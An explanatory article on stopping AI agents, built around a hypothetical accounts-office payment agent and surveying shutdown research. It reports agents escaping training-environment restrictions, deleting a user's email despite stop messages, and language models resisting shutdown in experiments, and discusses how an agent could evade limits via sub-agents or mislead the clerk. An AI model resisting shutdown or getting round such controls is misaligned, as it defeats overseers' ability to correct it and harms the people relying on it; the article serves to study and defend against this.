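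Deciding to stop an agent can be slow even after an alert. In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

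A default can prevent this kind of indecision. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI's responders had to pause an agent's activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Thirty minutes would be too long for the accounts office, because its agent needs only 25 to send a month's payments.

The person who notices the problem also needs the authority to act. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* cites a study by Oren Perez of 1,213 AI incidents. In about 80% of them, there was no usable way to stop the system, and in four out of five of those cases the gap was legal rather than technical. Infosecurity Magazine reported in May that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. In the accounts office, the clerk should be able to stop the agent without first asking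 the owner.

### How much harm happens before the stop

The office can estimate its loss with a formula:

harm = (actions per minute × stop delay in minutes + actions in progress) × loss per action

"Actions in progress" are those that the agent has already started and the stop doesn't cancel. If an agent made 20 payments a minute, each of €1,500, and took three minutes to stop, it would send out €90,000 during the delay. Another 40 payments already in progress at the bank would bring the total to €150,000. These figures treat every payment as a complete loss, so if only one in ten were wrong, the loss would be a tenth as large.

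The office's daily limit of €40,000 would keep the loss below this. But the agent could spend almost the whole limit in 78 seconds by making 26 average payments. A stop that took three minutes would come too late to save any of that day's money, although it would protect the next day's.

The formula also gives the longest delay the office can allow. If the agent is paying at full speed, the clerk would have to notice the problem and stop it within 30 seconds to keep the loss to €15,000. Even professional teams can take longer. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That was quick enough to contain the incident, and the institute found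 no real-world harm, but the invoice agent could make 1,200 payments in an hour.

### Why a rate limit can do more than a stop button

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If the payment software allows ten payments an hour and the clerk takes most of an hour to stop the agent, the office can lose only about €15,000, assuming payments of average size. Unlike a stop button, the limit works before anyone notices a problem.

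It would also cause the office little inconvenience. The agent would need just over two hours for an average day's 23 payments. On the last day of the month it would need eight hours for 80 payments, so it would have to start in the morning.

If a limit of ten payments an hour restarts on the hour, the agent can send ten payments at 9:59 and ten more at 10:00. An attacker could also reach the daily limit in 24 seconds with eight payments of the largest size allowed. Requiring six minutes between payments is better. A three-minute stop delay would then allow only one bad payment, and an attacker would need 42 minutes to reach the daily limit. The software should count all payments from the office's account, whichever agent requests them. Otherwise, an agent could get around the limit by starting other agents.

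A slower agent also gives the clerk time to check whether a problem is real before stopping it. Suppose stopping the agent for a false alarm costs €23, because the clerk then has to send the day's 23 payments by hand. At full speed, a malfunctioning agent could lose €30,000 a minute. Even if one more minute of checking would show whether the problem was real, the clerk should stop the agent first unless the chance of a real problem is below about 1 in 1,300. With six minutes between payments, the agent could lose about €250 a minute, and the clerk could reasonably check first if the chance was below about 8%.

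Rate limits are weaker against harm that continues for a long time. At ten payments an hour, the agent could send 640 between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. Even with the daily limit, the office could lose €80,000 on Saturday and Sunday. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments in office hours, and allow nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The payment software could also refuse payments when nobody is at work.

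A rate limit also can't help when a single action does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion. An action like that needs a hold or an approval beforehand.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight had limits on its trading positions, but some were not connected to anything that could stop its orders. The software was an ordinary program, but an AI agent can also take many wrong actions in a short time.

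The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the losses to an update that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. That server still held old code for dividing a customer's order into smaller ones. The code had once stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and had not retested the rest. When the update's new setting activated the old code, the server kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

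Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute and lost an average of $115 on each. No single loss would have mattered much to a large broker, but together they cost Knight more than $10 million a minute.

Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the opening.

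When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it and the monitoring screen didn't show it. The screen's figures also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight did have automatic shutdown elsewhere, for some of one trading group's strategies.

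Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. Its engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too, and the erroneous orders increased. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

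The accounts office should therefore stop the payments first and look for the cause afterwards. It should also send alerts where the clerk will see them, and have the software enforce its limits without waiting for anyone to read them. Stopping the payments won't recover money already sent, just as Knight still owned the unwanted positions after its system stopped sending orders.

### Telling the agent to stop

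The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this doesn't always work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to sort through her inbox and to confirm before acting. It started deleting her email instead. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her desktop computer.

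An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails, according to Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, which said that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologised and promised not to do it again.

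Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, where it performed well. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, which shortens the record of a long session so that the model can continue. According to Çıtak, compaction removed her instruction to wait.

All of this coverage relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots. These are good evidence that her messages didn't stop the agent, but the cause is less certain. Her explanation is plausible, because OpenAI has also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and it trained a later model to retain them better. The NCSC suggests repeating important instructions when software compresses an agent's context, but warns organisations not to rely on instructions alone.

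Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still deleting and decided at once to stop it. The delay came from sending the order and getting it to take effect. A stop message is only more text for the model, which has to receive it, interpret it correctly and follow it. An agent might resist the order, but even a cooperative one can fail to act on it. The clerk therefore needs a stop control that works from a phone and doesn't go through the agent.

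### Stopping the agent from outside

The office can also end the agent's process, revoke its credentials, cut its network connection or cut its link to the model. Each leaves something running:

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent | Whatever the agent agrees to stop | Everything else, including sub-agents that don't get the message |
| Ending its process | The program that runs the agent | Sub-agents on other machines, scheduled jobs that restart it, queued payments |
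| Revoking its credentials | New requests to services that check them | Work on its own machine, jobs that use other credentials, sessions that a service doesn't recheck |
| Cutting its network | New contact with other systems | Programs on its own machine, jobs already running elsewhere |
| Cutting its link to the model | New decisions by that model | Scripts it has started, queued jobs, sub-agents that use another model |

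None of these methods recalls an instruction that another system has already received. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction just before someone stops it. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still cancellable.

Stopping an agent can take more than closing a window. ServiceNow, which makes business software, tells users whose agent is stuck to try the "cancel" button on its workflow first. If the agent is still stuck, an administrator can end the underlying job.

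Revoking an agent's credentials is useful for payments because the bank or payment software then refuses the agent's requests, whatever the agent does. But the agent needs its own login. If it shares the clerk's, revoking that login also locks out the clerk, who may need it to cancel payments. Specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend giving each agent a separate identity for this sort of control. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks credentials for one request, one agent or a whole company. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

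OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, stops a research job by cutting off its access to the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an ID, which it must present each time it requests output from a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone stops the job, Control Room refuses its requests. OpenAI put this critical safeguard at the point of access to the model because many different research programs use the models and their code often changes.

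A stop order takes up to 35 seconds to work, because the system temporarily stores authorisations to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. This prevents a fault from disabling the stop, but it would also halt all the work that depends on Control Room. That would be acceptable for the accounts office, since the clerk can send a day's payments by hand.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do, and that a job can keep running after it loses access to the model. If the invoice agent had already started a script to send 300 payments, cutting its link to the model would not stop the script. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for the system.

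The NCSC advises organisations to combine methods of stopping an agent. In a post on 20 August 2026, it said they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may require more than ending the agent's process, and that the NCSC recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication with the model's infrastructure.

Some of the NCSC's other advice also makes an agent easier to stop. A proxy, a program that passes on the agent's requests, can add the credentials so that the agent never holds them. An organisation could then cut off access at the proxy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends running the agent, its supporting systems and its model separately where possible. This should make it easier to disconnect one without losing the others.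 The advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it.

For the accounts office, a sensible stop control would do four things in this order:

1. Freeze every payment that has not yet gone to the bank.
2. Revoke the credentials of the agent and anything it has started.
3. Cut the link to the model and end the remaining processes.
4. Show the clerk which payments the bank has already received, so that the clerk can call the bank.

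The software should freeze the payment queue instead of deleting it, because the clerk needs a record of what the agent was about to pay. Nothing in the queue should go out until the clerk releases it. The 24-hour hold would give the clerk a day to catch most bad payments, but only if stopping the agent also pauses the hold's countdown.

### When an immediate stop is worse

Engineers have precise terms for different ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

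- Category 0 cuts power to the machine's actuators, the parts that make it move, immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. Cutting the power immediately isn't always safer. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet would drop its load, and a heavy grinding wheel might spin longer than if its motor had braked it.

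An AI agent's permissions play a role similar to a machine's actuators. Cutting all permissions immediately resembles a category 0 stop. Letting software complete the current step before withdrawing them resembles category 1. Pausing the agent but leaving its permissions in place resembles category 2. OpenAI uses this kind of pause for long sessions, where a monitor can halt the agent and ask the user to check its work. If the alert is false, the user lets the agent continue. A pause like this is convenient in doubtful cases but unsuitable in an emergency, because the agent could resume with all its powers.

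If the clerk cuts off the payment software after it sends a payment but before it records it, the agent may later pay the same invoice twice, as it might if the bank's confirmation were lost. With a category 1 stop, the software would record the payment and then refuse the next one. This would take a few seconds and allow at most one more payment.

The payment software should control this sequence, since the agent may be the source of the problem. If the current payment isn't complete after ten seconds, the software should withdraw the agent's permissions anyway and leave the invoice marked "sending" until someone has checked with the bank.

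Stopping the agent immediately is better when the current step is itself dangerous, such as deleting records or sending data to an attacker. Yue had no reason to let OpenClaw finish a batch of deletions. The office should decide in advance which actions the software may finish before it stops, because the clerk won't have time to work this out during an emergency.

### Testing the stop

The office can't tell from a settings page whether its stop control works. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion article by Tsipursky, proposes a shutdown drill for companies that run networks. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including one in a queue, and withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks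 ended and the logs recorded what happened.

The accounts office could run a drill like this:

1. The owner sets up a test copy of the payment software without the rate limit, and gives the agent 200 simulated payments and a sub-agent to help.
2. Partway through, the owner makes the payments visibly wrong without warning the clerk.
3. The clerk stops the agent from a phone, using only the written instructions.
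4. The owner checks the software's records, tries the revoked credentials and looks for anything still running.
5. The owner writes down how long the clerk took to notice, decide and send the order, and how long the order took to work.

The office can then replace the assumed three minutes in the formula with the measured delay. A test copy can't show whether the bank would cancel a payment, so the office should also send one cent between two of its own accounts and try to cancel the transfer.

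Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing agents before they get any access to systems, and testing them together if they will work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages during a security test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing a single agent won't show whether the others would keep going after it stops.

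The US trading rule that Knight broke requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year. That is probably not often enough for an AI agent, because a vendor can change the model or add a tool at any time. The office should repeat the drill after any change to the model, the agent's permissions or the payment software. It should also test the stop before restarting an agent it has had to shut down. Three US agencies recommend the same check for developers of advanced AI in voluntary practices published in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for when the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it.

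A monthly drill would also be affordable. If it took half an hour of the clerk's time, it would cost €180 a year, about 3% of what the agent saves. But twelve successful drills in a row would be limited evidence of reliability, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

Software can test part of the stop more often. Each morning it could revoke a test credential and confirm that a simulated payment fails. If this test used the same mechanism as a real stop, then after 250 successful tests in a row, the mechanism's failure rate would probably be no higher than 1.2%. The monthly drill would still be necessary, because the morning test can't measure how quickly the clerk notices a problem and decides to act.

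## Would an agent accept being stopped?

A stop control outside the agent matters partly because the agent may not always stop when told to. It may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and Stuart Russell put it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the clerk shuts down the invoice agent at noon, the afternoon's invoices stay unpaid. An agent whose only goal was to pay invoices would do better if the clerk couldn't shut it down.

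Researchers call this instrumental convergence because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains that an agent "wants" something in this sense if it acts as though it wants it, so the argument doesn't require the agent to have feelings.

The argument is weaker for an agent with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent might also have the goal of respecting people's wishes, which would count against resisting them. We would need to know the agent's goals and how it weighs them to predict what it would do.

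Two mathematical versions of the argument are meant to work without that knowledge. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that, for most goals, the best strategy avoids shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values is poor evidence of how that agent will behave.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can return to repeatedly. They assumed that all sets of rewards that fit the agent's training are equally likely. If one set makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for the two options gives another set that favours carrying on, as long as the agent cares enough about the future. Shutdown is therefore the best choice in at most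 half of the cases, or at most one in ten if there are nine such states.

Thorstad rejects the assumption because what agents learn carries over to new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. This is a good reply to the calculation, but it doesn't show that agents have learned to accept shutdown.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

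Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the property that designers would like an agent to have. A corrigible agent cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite any incentive to resist. It has to meet at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
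- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it changes itself or creates other agents.

They then studied a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent the press or cause it. Any agents it creates should obey the button too. Unless someone presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

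One possible solution is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the right size for the reward is hard to set. Suppose the invoice agent's expected score for a day's work is 100 points, and there is a 20% chance that the clerk will press the button. Disabling the button would take time and reduce the agent's score by 5 points.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Best alternative |
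|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 | Disable it: 95 |
| 100 points | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100 | No alternative is better |
| 150 points | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110 | Make sure the clerk presses it: 150 |

If the reward for being stopped is too large, the agent might misbehave on purpose so that the clerk stops it. The right reward also changes during the day. If a large batch of invoices arrives at 11 a.m., the agent expects to earn more than 100 points from working, so a reward of 100 for being stopped is too small.

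Utility indifference, a method proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the agent's score for its normal work and S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

f = expected N if nobody presses − expected S if somebody presses

This makes the two outcomes equal in expected value, so the agent has no reason to give up even a little to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would also shut down when someone pressed it, but they found two serious faults in this approach.

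The agent has no reason to preserve the shutdown mechanism. Suppose it starts a second agent to help with the invoices, and making this helper obey the shutdown button takes one extra second. If the helper kept paying invoices after a shutdown, the first agent would get a lower S, but f would rise to make up for it. The first agent would therefore save time by not making the helper obey the button.

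An agent that is compensated for being shut down can also gain by arranging when the shutdown button gets pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The compensation for a press equals that expected score, so the agent gets 10 points after tails too. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An invoice agent could do something similar by getting itself shut down on days when it would score badly.

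"Corrigibility" (2015) lists requirements for an agent that accepts being shut down, and reports that no known design meets them all. It isn't clear how hard such an agent should work to keep its shutdown button working. If it put this above everything else, it might spend all its time checking the button.

### The off-switch game

In Soares and colleagues' model, pressing the shutdown button gives the agent no information about whether its work is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

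The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0:

| Robot's choice | Good action (70%) | Bad action (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
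| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting, because the person prevents the bad outcome and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

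Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when e is less than 6/13, or about 0.46, so the person can be wrong almost half the time and still be worth consulting.

The result is less reassuring if people approve bad actions and refuse good ones at different rates. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If the person in the game approved bad actions at that rate, the agent would do better by waiting than by acting only if the person refused fewer than about 12% of good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favourable model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

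The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim at the person's benefit rather than a score such as the number of invoices paid. It must be uncertain about that benefit and treat the person's choice as evidence of it. The person must know enough about the proposed action to judge it. The game also has only one round, and waiting costs nothing, whereas a clerk's attention costs the accounts office €0.50 a minute.

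### An agent that is sure of its goal

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and an expected 10 × (1 − e) by waiting for a human's decision, where e is the chance that the human wrongly stops it. Waiting therefore never helps the robot, and it lowers the expected payoff whenever the human might make that mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this. They add that deferring can be wrong, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

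The robot's incentive to wait for a person's decision weakens well before the robot is certain. If it gives the action a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the chance that the person decides wrongly. Waiting is therefore better only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. A useful agent learns what people want, and as it becomes more confident, it has less reason to wait for them. That is a problem because an agent that has misread "pay the outstanding invoices" may be just as confident as one that has understood it.

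Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection the year before. An agent may be uncertain only about the details of a goal that is itself wrong. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing their displeasure. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

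Later versions of the game make the human more realistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person isn't fully rational, the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each know things that the other doesn't, and giving either one more information can make the AI defer more often or less often. The accounts office therefore can't assume that an agent will defer more readily if it has better access to the office's records.

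### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game concerns an agent that already understands its situation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines whether an agent would learn through trial and error to avoid interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes in a warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to go out. A robot could learn to disable its shutdown button in the same way.

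Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to have an interruption temporarily override the agent's choice of action, instead of treating it as an event in the agent's environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-term value of each action. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

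- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If a person forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still bases its estimate on the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa bases its estimate on the forced action and learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action it would have chosen without the interruption.

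The proofs for these methods assume that the number of situations is limited, that the agent can reach each one from any other, and that it keeps exploring all of them. Some interruptions also have to fail while the agent learns, or it might never find out what happens in the situations where people stop it. The chance that an interruption takes effect therefore has to start below 100% and rise toward it over time.

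Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent too complex for any computer to run. In that proof, pressing the stop button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. An accounts office could hardly accept that failure rate for live payments, though a developer might in a simulation.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards. The proofs also cover only what an agent learns from its own interruptions, but a language model may have read about shutdown before anyone interrupts it.

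### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise a numerical score. Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class. His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Roughly, the theorems are:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
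2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now to prevent or cause a press later, and a more patient agent will accept a higher cost.

An invoice agent that planned for the whole quarter would give up more of today's work to keep running than one that planned only for today.

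The first theorem depends on several conditions. For example, the agent's preference between two outcomes can't change when a third becomes available, and it has to plan by predicting its own later choices. It must also care only about the results of its actions, and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thornley intends the theorems to help designers. An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can look for one that is safe to give up.

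Thorstad's main reply is that being asked to stop may change what an agent prefers. An agent that cares about people might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. He compares it to his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down also gives the agent information, because people usually have a reason for making one. Thornley had argued that it is hard to make agents always do what people want, and hard to train them not to tamper with a shutdown button. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

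His paper concerns threats to humanity's survival, and he argues partly from the size of the harm. Such a catastrophe would set back most goals, so an agent would have its own reasons to avoid one. That doesn't help the accounts office much, because an agent could send €40,000 to the wrong supplier without harming its other goals, and it might not take the clerk's message as a sign of anything serious.

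### Incomplete preferences

Thornley and his colleagues have explored dropping another common assumption, that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Someone choosing between two very different jobs may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after one employer adds €1 to the salary. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because an indifferent person would then prefer the job with the extra euro.

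The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The invoice agent would prefer 20 correct payments by noon to 15 by noon, but would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at six. It would therefore have no reason to prevent a shutdown, even if more invoices arrived at 11 a.m. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a version of the off-switch game in which the AI can block or cause its own shutdown.

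Thorstad describes how Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They scored the agents in two ways. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

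Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets ten. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages 5.5, yet both agents get a perfect usefulness score. The loss grows with the number of coins in the long game. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

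The tax would probably be small for an agent with fixed working hours, which rarely has a good reason to extend its own run, but it could be large for a research agent that must decide how long to continue an investigation. Success in a grid world is also only early evidence of how an agent would behave when it works with email and bank accounts.

### A drive to survive, or confusion?

In experiments, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a drive to survive or confusion about which instruction to follow.

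Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But the models had been told to finish the list, and nobody had told them which instruction took priority.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% after a clearer instruction, and fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that explaining exactly how to comply removed the resistance in three leading models, as did telling the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a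 drive to survive should have resisted more when told it would be replaced, so this is fairly good evidence that confusion caused the resistance, at least in those models and that task.

Confusion doesn't fully explain why agents fail to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) reduced one source of confusion by letting agents check whether a stop request came from a trusted operator. It tested seven models by inserting stop requests at different points in recorded programming sessions. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the source of the sessions. Some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine.

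Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which agents had no way to check a request, and others in which they hid a fake stop request in data that the agent read. The results for one set of tasks were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
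| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 seems to have treated requests it couldn't check as suspect, which made it hard to stop but also hard to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for anyone, so a supplier could halt an agent like it with a line of text in an invoice.

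The agents' stated reasons for carrying on don't suggest a drive to survive. On these tasks, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22% put the task first. When warned to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But Biyani and colleagues point out that a stated reason doesn't establish why a model acted. They didn't run the agents' commands in the programming-benchmark tests, so those results show what the models tried to do next, but not whether anyone could have stopped them.

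Instrumental convergence would also predict that an agent puts its task first, since the argument doesn't depend on a separate wish to survive. For the clerk, the payments continue under either explanation, but the dispute matters for how developers should train models. If the cause is confusion, clearer instructions may be enough, but if it is the goal itself, developers would have to change what the agent aims at.

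### A stop that needs no cooperation

This gives the accounts office another reason to keep its stop control outside the agent. Thornley contrasts powerful agents with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on people. The invoice agent may have information about shutdown, but the office can still deny it the means to interfere.

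No path on the reach graph should lead from the agent's permissions to the stop control. The agent must not be able to change the control's settings, issue itself new credentials, silence the clerk's alerts or start helpers that the control doesn't cover. The payment software should recognise the clerk by their login, so a fake request in an invoice can't trigger the stop.

The agent could still influence the clerk, for example by saying that the strange payments are a known fault that will soon correct itself. This might be an honest mistake, but it would delay the stop as much as a lie. The clerk should decide from the payment records, and the written instructions should let the clerk stop the agent without hearing its explanation.

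Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on restraints alone to contain a system that has an incentive to resist its creators, because an agent more intelligent than its designers might find a way around limits that looked secure. They would rather build one that never has that incentive. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and an office that buys its agent from a vendor can't redesign it. The office does control the external stop, which becomes less dependable as the agent gains skill and permissions.

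With little effort, the office can still encourage the agent to cooperate. It can tell the agent that a stop order takes priority over unpaid invoices, explain how to comply, and give it a way to check that an order is genuine. It should then test the stop without relying on the agent's cooperation. In a monthly drill, the owner could replace the agent with a simple script that ignores every message and keeps requesting simulated payments. If the clerk can stop the script, the control doesn't depend on the agent's consent.

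## When should an agent's powers be widened or withdrawn?

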